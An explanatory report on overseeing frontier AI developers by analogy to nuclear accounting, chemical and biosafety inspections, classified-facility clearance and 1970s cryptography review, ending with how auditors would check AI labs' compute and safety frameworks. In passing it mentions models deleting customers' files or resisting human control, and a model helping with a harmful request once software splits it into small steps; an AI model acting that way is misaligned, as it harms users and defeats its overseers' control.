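*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar review for AI that would become stricter over time. At first, developers would have to tell the government about any planned training run above a threshold, then commonly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A US executive order in force at the time already required developers to report such runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

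Later, a developer might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write these. The AI version would describe the abilities and risks the developer expects and how the developer plans to protect the weights and test the model. Outside assessors could comment on the case or carry out the assessment themselves. Eventually regulators might have to approve the run, and they would refuse unless the developer showed that the risks were low enough.

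Belfield expects the burden to be small, because only a few companies can afford such runs and they already plan them carefully. The harder problem is that a reviewer may not be able to tell from the application how dangerous the model will be. A biologist who wants to make a bacterium resist an antibiotic can say so, and the CDC's 60 refusals all concerned proposals of that kind. The developer of a general-purpose model can state how much computation it will use and how it will guard the weights, but often cannot say whether the model will be able to help someone build a weapon. Belfield explains that this is why governments use computation as a proxy.

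With a computation threshold, developers at least know in advance whether a rule applies to them, which scientists often don't under the July 2026 biology policy. But the amount of computation is a crude guide to danger. Belfield accepts that the approach would make less sense if better algorithms reduced the computation needed. It could also miss specialized models, such as one trained on virus genomes to predict which mutations help a virus spread, which might need far less computation than the threshold. The developers of such a model could describe its purpose as clearly as a biologist describes an experiment, so it would suit a biology-style review well, but it could fall outside both the AI threshold and the biology policy.

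Biologists get unexpected results too, and the July policy's way of handling them may be the most useful part of the comparison. If an experiment turns out to fall under the ban, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar rule could require an AI developer to test its model at intervals during training, and to stop and report if the model showed a dangerous ability that the regulator had named in advance. Belfield also envisages independent tests throughout training. Reviewers could then base their approval on what the developer knows beforehand, such as its security, its test schedule and the results that would make it stop. This would work only if the tests were good enough to reveal the ability, and some of Anthropic's early tests may not have been.

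AI regulators also couldn't use conditions attached to research grants, which give US officials most of their influence over biologists. Frontier developers rely mainly on private money, so they could ignore such conditions. Belfield suggests that governments instead control access to advanced chips, letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate enough for a frontier training run. A company would then need permission regardless of who paid for its research, as a laboratory already does to work with anthrax.

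## How are nuclear, chemical and classified research checked?

Belfield's plan to ration advanced chips would work only if governments knew where the chips were. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades by accounting for stocks of nuclear material. This method suits plutonium better than pathogens, because a small pathogen sample can be grown into a larger supply. Taking enough plutonium for a bomb reduces the stock by that amount.

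### Nuclear accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Each site keeps a running account of the material that arrives and leaves. From time to time the operator measures everything on hand, and IAEA inspectors examine the account and repeat some of the measurements. They call the gap between the account and the measured stock "material unaccounted for," or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula:

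MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. The account should then show 110 kilograms. If staff measure 109.5, the MUF is half a kilogram.

Whether that half kilogram is alarming depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, so any gap means that something is wrong, even if it is only an error in the records. Powders and liquids stick to pipes, and every instrument has some error, so a gap is normal. The operator combines the uncertainties of all the measurements to estimate how large a gap could arise from measurement error alone.

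Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The agency also sets a detection time, the longest it should take to notice that such an amount is missing. An advisory group proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, and the agency later put them in its glossary.

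The method is weakest at large plants. If a factory processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a combined measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, which can show that someone opened a container even when any loss is too small for the measurements to detect.

Inspectors also learn little about undeclared sites from good accounts of declared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program, some of it near the research sites that the IAEA was checking. The following year the agency found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts. Since 1997, countries have been able to sign an additional agreement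 that lets inspectors visit more places and test surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

### Counting chips and computation

Inspectors can count advanced chips, as they can fuel rods, and expect the total to match the records. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique identity, recording its owners in a registry and auditing a random selection. Few companies make these chips or the machines used to produce them. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three firms, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers.

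Measurements of computation are uncertain, like measurements of nuclear powder in a pipe. Cloud companies already record chip use and network traffic for billing. Software trained on such signals has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power meters can show that a data center is busy but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

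Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a hostile owner could probably tamper with them. Purpose-built meters would be more trustworthy, but no working prototypes exist. By one estimate, the meters could take up to four years to develop and another four to install widely. For now, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check a developer's claims about how much computation it used, so an inspector would have to reconcile the company's own computing records.

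AI's closest equivalent to a significant quantity is the computation threshold in some laws and proposals. The plutonium figure has a firmer basis because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold can soon cover too many models.

This kind of accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place and the inventory still balances. An auditor would have to examine records of who opened the files and what left the company's network, and a capable thief may have altered those records too.

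### An IAEA for AI

The nuclear comparison has led to proposals for an international AI agency. Like the IAEA, the agency Belfield proposes would both share the benefits of research and monitor compliance. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes, which would start by testing models together. Later the agency would set common safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, and try out inspections of data centers.

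Belfield would enforce this through a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their national rules. This would give countries a reason to join, but only as long as a few allied countries still control the supply. Belfield accepts that the plan would also be much less attractive if developers learned to train frontier models on widely scattered chips.

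Timing is also a problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed, and chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by the time they are ready. The paper proposes aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Revealing tampering is technically easier than preventing it, but a broken seal helps only if someone inspects it and a government acts on the result.

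An AI agency would also need a way to find secret sites. Large data centers draw a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect, which makes a secret frontier training run harder to hide than a room of vials. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so an agency that watched for training could still miss someone running a stolen model.

### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two full-time inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where the operator must provide them with an office. They can enter almost any part of the plant, and staff must not warn one another that an inspector is coming. They watch repairs, attend meetings and read reports of faults, so they see the plant on ordinary days as well as on days the operator has prepared for. The NRC moves them to other sites after several years to keep them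 from growing too close to the people they inspect.

The NRC instead visits university research reactors, typically every year or two. Most are far smaller than a power plant and hold much less radioactive material. The Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to regulate them no more than necessary, so that research can flourish. The NRC inspects research reactors less closely because they usually pose less danger, but that is not a safe assumption about research at a frontier AI developer.

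Even a permanent inspector can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site.

Permanent inspectors would suit AI labs in one respect, because staff change models and safeguards too often for yearly visits to be enough. The METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic had some of the access a resident inspector would have, but only by invitation and for a single task. A resident inspector would need an account on the internal systems, access to the meetings where staff decide on releases, and enough expertise to notice when an explanation doesn't make sense. This need not take many inspectors. Belfield expects international rules to concern five to ten companies, so two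 inspectors per company would total 10 to 20, plus more for companies that need them at several sites.

### Inspecting around secrets

Many chemicals that could go into a weapon also go into medicines, pesticides or plastics. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons therefore visit ordinary factories to check that the equipment and production match what the country has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, even a military base. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

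A government that had to admit such inspectors could still protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned or controlled substance is present, and it may ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it covered has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

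The treaty largely exempts small research laboratories from this system. Countries do not have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research or medicine, or open it to routine inspection.

In an AI lab, managed access might mean that the weights stay sealed while an inspector runs an agreed test and sees only the result. Chemical inspectors can bring their own instruments and look for a particular molecule. AI inspectors would need an equally specific list of what to look for and testing software that the company does not control. Otherwise, they would have to take the company's word. They also could not let the company keep its computers logged off, because most of what they came to check would be on them.

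### Clearance to hold secrets

A US company that handles classified information needs a facility clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor the company for a contract that requires access to such information. For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns the company and whether a foreign government or investor could influence it. Senior managers also need their own clearances.

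The company must then inspect its own security every year, run a program to detect employees who might leak secrets, and report suspicious contacts. Officials visit to review its security and can withdraw the clearance, which puts its classified contracts at risk.

This method directly addresses the theft of weights, which material accounting can't detect. It would also set a demanding standard for AI developers. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He suggests developers may need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels, which are meant to withstand foreign states.

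A law could require similar reviews without classifying the research, but requiring full clearance would exclude many of the people who do the work, because the US government generally grants clearances only to citizens. Clearance also shows only that a company can keep a secret, not that its model is safe, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the model's safety.

### The cryptographers of the 1970s

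None of these methods gives officials much control over ideas. The closest precedent for trying to control ideas is in cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, dominated the field until university researchers began publishing powerful new methods in the 1970s. The NSA feared that their papers would lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, or expose weaknesses in American codes.

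In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting encryption papers at a conference could break arms export law. The society went ahead, though faculty advisers presented some students' papers to make sure their universities would defend them. The NSA's director later said the employee had acted on his own, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The Patent Office also ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

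The NSA had little legal support for stopping private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes an internal Justice Department memo from 1978, which concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the arms export rules for this purpose. Nuclear weapons research is an exception because, under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making atomic weapons is "born classified," even if a private citizen works it out alone.

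The NSA had more influence over publicly funded research. The National Science Foundation asked it to comment on grant proposals on cryptography, and in 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of a widely used encryption method. The foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

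At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education convened a group of researchers and officials to look for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could request changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. The author could ignore the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system might become compulsory.

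By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) reports that the review was still running in 1996 and had apparently done no lasting harm to research. Pierce, however, had written that in the early years researchers mostly ignored the system and the NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws instead. The figures don't show which account is right. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so 46 was a substantial share, but the researchers with the most sensitive results may have been the least willing to submit them.

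The NSA's main worry was that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein also doubted that the model would work in most other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, the reviewing agency was expert in the subject, and troublesome papers were rare.

### The 2026 requests to pause

In 2026, AI models produced the kind of results the NSA had feared. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On December 2, the NSA had urged a faster move to quantum-resistant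 cryptography.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (The Block, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report published the same day as VandeHei's. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October.

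The joint statement does not announce a pause. The news agency AFP, in the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), wrote that it appeared to confirm the companies were still running tests. Both accounts could be true, since a company could stop searching for new attacks and still test what each new model can do before release. Outsiders have no way to find out whether this is the case, but an audit could settle the question.

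According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering further restrictions, including security clearances for AI staff who do sensitive cryptography, limits on commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in codes, and a requirement that the NSA see any important code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He approves of the arrangement but likens it to a secret regulatory regime. The 1980s review at least had published procedures and a right of appeal.

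Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break American encryption. Critics doubt that a pause would prevent this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories can make the same discoveries. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the secrecy because people who rely on the older codes have to trust that the labs are not hiding attacks from them.

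A delay could be useful even if rivals eventually catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, and every month without a public attack gives other organizations time to do the same. The delay's value depends on how far behind the rivals are, which neither side has shown. The government would also struggle to verify a pause. An inspector can see that a reactor has shut down, but a company can study codes on the same chips it uses for everything else, and much of that work looks like ordinary mathematics.

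## Do inspections make laboratories safer?

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others. Accident numbers also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. To find out whether inspection itself improves safety, researchers have studied factories and other ordinary workplaces where regulators chose some of their visits by lottery. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial on laboratories that handle pathogens, so the evidence about them comes mainly from accident investigations.

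### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 others in the same industries and regions. When several businesses were eligible for a comparison, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees.

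Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. There was no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove companies out of business.

The California study counted workers' compensation claims, which employers have no new reason to record after an inspection. Employers must also keep a log of injuries, but inspectors often find gaps in it and order fuller records, which can make injuries seem to rise. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress about the study, described how the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled.

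The researchers did not know which businesses had entered the lottery and lost, so they had to pick their comparison group from uninspected businesses in general. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, but noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports a smaller effect. Over four years, workplaces that OSHA chose for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. OSHA inspected only about 80% of these workplaces, and those it inspected had 4% fewer such injuries, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. Each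 inspection cost the agency about $3,400.

This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The true benefit may be larger than the estimate, because OSHA inspected 24% of the unchosen workplaces within the next three years. Even so, the federal study was much larger and used a true lottery, so its estimate of 3% to 4% is probably a better guide than California's 9.4%. Routine safety inspections seem to prevent some injuries at a low price, but not most of them.

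### Why more inspections may change little

In an experiment in India, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than before.

The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to send inspectors, it concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Random visits mostly reached plants that were not among the worst polluters, so inspectors had less to correct. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random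 visits would. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

A law that only sets a number of inspections per year could therefore achieve little. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could easily visit them all. It would be harder to choose which teams and systems to examine during the visit.

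### The difficulty of measuring laboratory safety

A study that chose pathogen laboratories for inspection by lottery would probably not detect an effect of this size. The federal figures imply that a typical inspected workplace would have had about 20 serious injuries in four years without an inspection, and the researchers still needed thousands of workplaces to find even a doubtful result. The Select Agent Program covers only 230 institutions, and none of the releases reported to it in 2024 made anyone ill. Researchers could count releases instead of illnesses, but laboratories report releases themselves, so an inspection might change what they report as well as how safely they work.

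Accident investigations are weaker evidence because nobody investigates an accident that an inspector prevented, but they show in detail what inspectors missed.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah used gamma radiation to kill anthrax spores, then sent them to laboratories that were developing detectors and other defenses. In May 2015, a private company found that some of the spores it had received were alive. According to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors since 2004. Nobody is known to have caught the disease, but 31 people took preventive treatment.

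Dugway had tested every batch and certified that the spores were dead. When staff used a new method to retest the 33 batches still in storage, they found live spores in 17. The first Pentagon review concluded that the tests were the main problem, according to *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service. Dugway tested only 5% of each batch, the smallest share among the four military laboratories that did this work. If ten live spores remained in a batch, scattered at random, a 5% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). Spores damaged by radiation can also take longer to grow, so a test may end before they show any growth.

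According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), inspectors examined written procedures and the condition of the building, but not the methods Dugway used to produce dead spores. They came only every two to three years. When laboratories knew of a visit in advance, they prepared extensively and tended to cut back their work with dangerous organisms.

More frequent visits would not have helped if inspectors had accepted Dugway's method of irradiating spores, and comparing Dugway with similar laboratories might have reassured them. A Pentagon official told Congress that all four military laboratories were irradiating spores under conditions the experimental data did not cover (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program*, 2016).

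An inspector who asked how often batches failed their tests might still have noticed the danger. At the same hearing, Daniel Sosin of the CDC said that Dugway had repeatedly found live spores after irradiation and irradiated those batches again. He thought this should have warned the laboratory that its margin of safety was too small. In 2007, Dugway had shipped anthrax after its own test showed live spores, and the laboratory that received it also found live spores. The inspector general of the US health department responded with a letter but no fine, since a fine would only have moved money from one part of the government to another. He sent a second letter after Dugway shipped botulinum toxin without authorization in 2010.

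Investigators disagreed about how much the staff were to blame. Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) quotes the Pentagon review's finding that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly." Five months later, the U.S. Army described a culture of complacency since at least 2008 and found that some staff had manipulated the documents certifying that spores were dead. But the Army could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because scientists did not know enough about how spores survive radiation.

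An AI developer could likewise run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model if the tests were too weak to reveal what the model could do.

The Select Agent Program also had incomplete information about how common this kind of failure was. It knew of 10 cases from 2003 through 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more. The program's reporting form did not require laboratories to identify such failures. The program has since added a category for them and issued guidance on how to prove that a method of killing pathogens works. The Defense Department also made changes, but GAO found in 2018 that the department had no way to measure whether they worked.

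### Unreported infections at Texas A&M

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning a chamber in which scientists had turned the bacteria into an airborne mist. She was an experienced tuberculosis researcher, but nobody had trained her to work with *Brucella*. Her loose-fitting protective glasses were adequate for tuberculosis, but investigators concluded that the *Brucella* had entered through her eyes. She fell ill more than six weeks later, and her doctor first thought she had the flu.

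The university had at most seven days after discovering the infection to report it, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. It did not do so until 2007, after an activist group, the Sunshine Project, had learned of the case. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* reports that the group obtained the documents through freedom of information requests. GAO testified to Congress in October 2007 that its staff had visited the university in November 2006 and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were present, and none mentioned it.

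CDC inspectors had also made a routine visit in 2006, which GAO's testimony dates to February 22 in one passage and to April in another. The date affects how much they could have discovered. In February the worker had no symptoms and nobody knew she was infected, but by mid-April she had been diagnosed, and inspectors might have learned of it by asking about staff illness. Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* says that one employee was at home sick during the inspection, which fits April better.

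GAO says the inspectors also failed to notice unauthorized experiments and missing vials and animals. Prompted by an outside tip, the CDC returned to investigate after the university's late report. It found medical records showing that several other workers had raised levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The earlier inspectors had missed this evidence, and the university had not reported it. On June 30, 2007, the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents.

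The university argued that some workers might have been exposed to the Q fever bacterium elsewhere. It then decided to report an exposure only if the worker developed symptoms, even though about half of infected people never do. The CDC disagreed but conceded that it needed to define exposure more clearly. Until it did, a laboratory could reduce its reported exposures by choosing a narrower definition.

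### Leaking drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where several laboratories worked with the live virus. The disease spreads rapidly among livestock, and an epidemic in 2001 had cost British taxpayers more than £3 billion.

Investigators found cracked and leaking drains at the site, with tree roots growing into the pipes, according to GAO. They could not establish the cause, but suspected that contaminated wastewater had leaked into the soil and that vehicles then carried the virus away. Nobody at the site regularly tested the drains, and a disagreement over who had to maintain a key pipe may have contributed to the escape.

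The laboratories needed a license to work with the virus, but the licensing system had not ensured that anyone regularly checked the wastewater pipes. An inspector could have found every laboratory clean and every door sealed without learning that the pipes were leaking underground. To find the leak, the inspector would have had to trace where the virus could go after it left the room and ask who was responsible at each point.

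### The CDC's review of its inspectors

In July 2015, the CDC's director ordered a review of the agency's half of the Select Agent Program. He was responding to a USA Today investigation, according to CIDRAP's *CDC to review lab safety; DoD paints anthrax leaks as system failure*.

The CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* makes ten recommendations. One is to reduce the variation between inspectors, which some laboratories had complained about, by using measurements instead of judgment for more checklist items and giving inspectors better guidance and training for the items that still required judgment. Between 20% and 30% of final inspection reports had missed the 30-day target, which delayed repairs, so the reviewers asked the program to find out why. They also wanted it to grade faults by severity, concentrate penalties on the most dangerous violations, and publish more about what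 inspectors found.

The reviewers also recommended studying whether the faults that inspectors recorded were related to actual risk. The program had been inspecting laboratories for more than a decade, but the reviewers acknowledged that they did not fully understand how best to strengthen biosafety. They also pointed out that the incident report form used "release" both for a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet and for anthrax spores escaping into the community.

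Standard measurements would make inspections fairer and easier to compare, but they would not have exposed the problem at Dugway, where the faulty assumption was part of the accepted procedure. The Indian experiment also suggests that letting inspectors decide where to look can be valuable. A regulator can reduce variation by training inspectors or by giving them fewer decisions to make, but only training is likely to help them question a bad method.

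GAO also criticized the program's priorities. According to the Express Tribune's report on a 2017 GAO study, the program focused too much on physical security, such as preventing theft, and too little on errors that could harm researchers or the public. In testimony on the same study, GAO warned that some agencies' oversight of their own laboratories could create conflicts of interest. There was already some evidence of uneven treatment. The program had referred several laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill pathogens completely, but GAO found that it had not referred two such cases in 2014 at the health department, which includes the CDC.

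The program has since adopted some reforms. GAO reports that the program finalized its severity grades in 2017 and, in 2018, wrote procedures for suspending laboratories and putting them on corrective plans.

### What a low accident count can mean

A low number of reported accidents may mean that laboratories are safe, or that they are hiding accidents or failing to recognize them. Texas A&M did not report its infections when it should have, and Dugway did not know that most of its live shipments were live. GAO noted that institutions have reasons not to report accidents, since a report can bring bad publicity and put research funding at risk. Workers may also expect to be blamed for their own infections. GAO suggested learning from aviation, where investigators can analyze mistakes without attributing them to an individual.

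A rising count of reported incidents is equally hard to interpret, because laboratories may have become more honest about reporting. Comparisons between laboratories are also difficult, since one that reports every spill can look worse than one that reports none.

Defenders of inspection can reply that its main benefit, preventing accidents, goes unrecorded. A laboratory may repair a filter because it expects a visit, or report a spill because it could lose its registration for concealing it. Levine acknowledges that the California study did not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. If uninspected businesses also became safer because they feared a visit, the comparison understated the benefit.

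This is plausible, but deterrence depends on the chance of being caught and on the penalty. By July 2015, the health department's inspector general had imposed only 20 fines for select agent violations, totaling $2.4 million, an average of $120,000. Federal laboratories received letters instead, and Dugway kept shipping live anthrax for years after its first letter. Suspension is a much stronger threat, though neither Texas A&M nor Dugway faced it until someone outside the government exposed the problem.

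Regulators could test the defenders' argument by checking laboratories' reports against evidence that the laboratories do not control. They could look for unreported infections in a random sample of workers' medical records, or retest a random sample of shipments that a laboratory had certified as safe. A low accident count would be much better evidence of safety if these checks found few incidents that the laboratories had missed or concealed.

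## What would inspectors examine in an AI lab?

An inspector can catch a false report by comparing it with a record made for another purpose, and AI labs keep many such records. Their computers log which jobs ran on which chips, their software archives show who approved each change, and their staff argue about decisions in writing. An audit would compare these records with one another and with the company's public statements.

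Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for four kinds of risk. People may misuse a model, for example for cyberattacks or fraud. A model may behave in ways nobody intended, from deleting a customer's files to resisting human control. Thieves may take the weights or users' data, or someone may tamper with a model. Harm may also come from how people and models interact, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The California and New York laws leave out this last category. The proposal leaves out broad effects on society, such as economic upheaval, because it focuses on harm that an auditor can link to something a company did or failed to do.

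### Why testing the released model is not enough

Developers run many models at once, including research versions with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product. An accurate test of the public product alone can mislead people about the company because it doesn't cover the other models.

A company can also change the product without touching the weights, by connecting the model to a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its standing instructions. Any of these changes can make an earlier test result obsolete. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software splits the job into small steps. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong.

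Finally, a company that protects its public service well can still have poorly secured internal servers. Someone who steals a model's weights from those servers can run the model without any of the safeguards that the testers approved.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study the whole company, from its AI systems and computing hardware to the way it makes decisions. An auditor who knows who wrote a risk assessment and what pressure they were under can better judge how far to trust it.

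### Following the framework and having a good one

An auditor can assess compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low. Some of the same evidence is relevant to both.

| What the auditor examines | Compliance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Did staff run every test the framework promised? | Would those tests reveal the ability? |
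| Security of the weights | Did someone approve each person's access? | Would the controls stop a determined insider? |
| Release | Did the right person sign before the release? | Was the remaining risk low enough to accept? |

Compliance is easier to check, though safety frameworks are often too vague to check against directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests turning each commitment into a list of yes-or-no items. If a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after a release, the reviewer could ask whether it has assigned two people to monitor the case, whether it reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether staff meet to discuss the case after each release. A company could meet every item even if its safety case relied on a bad test.

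California's and New York's laws require developers to follow the plans they publish, but set no minimum standard for those plans, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require checks on both compliance with the plans and their adequacy. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to examine compliance. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed organization to assess adequacy and report at least every six months.

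Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. The bill leaves the method to regulators and assessors, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An audit that only checked compliance would avoid that problem, but it would have missed the failure at Dugway, where the approved way of killing anthrax didn't reliably work.

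### Computing and training records

The inspector checks whether the work a company has declared accounts for the computing it used, using evidence such as chip purchases and rentals, electricity records, and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. A large block of computing time that nobody can explain is a bad finding because, as Brundage and colleagues note, it could mean the company is misleading the auditor or doesn't fully understand its own activities.

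Inspectors would learn little from individual chips, because training and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a process of elimination in which inspectors would confirm that as much chip time as possible went to permitted work, until too little unconfirmed time remained for a forbidden training run. Nuclear inspectors account for plutonium in a similar way.

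Take an invented example. A lab has 100,000 chips, and an inspector reviews 90 days of records, or 9 million chip-days. The lab's declared training accounts for 6 million and its service to users for 2 million, which leaves 1 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, the missing time could have supplied:

1,000,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

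That is about a third of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which is too little to hide a complete run of that size, but three such quarters would be enough. The lab could also have used the time to train an existing model further, and the FRONTIER Act would add that computation to the original run's total.

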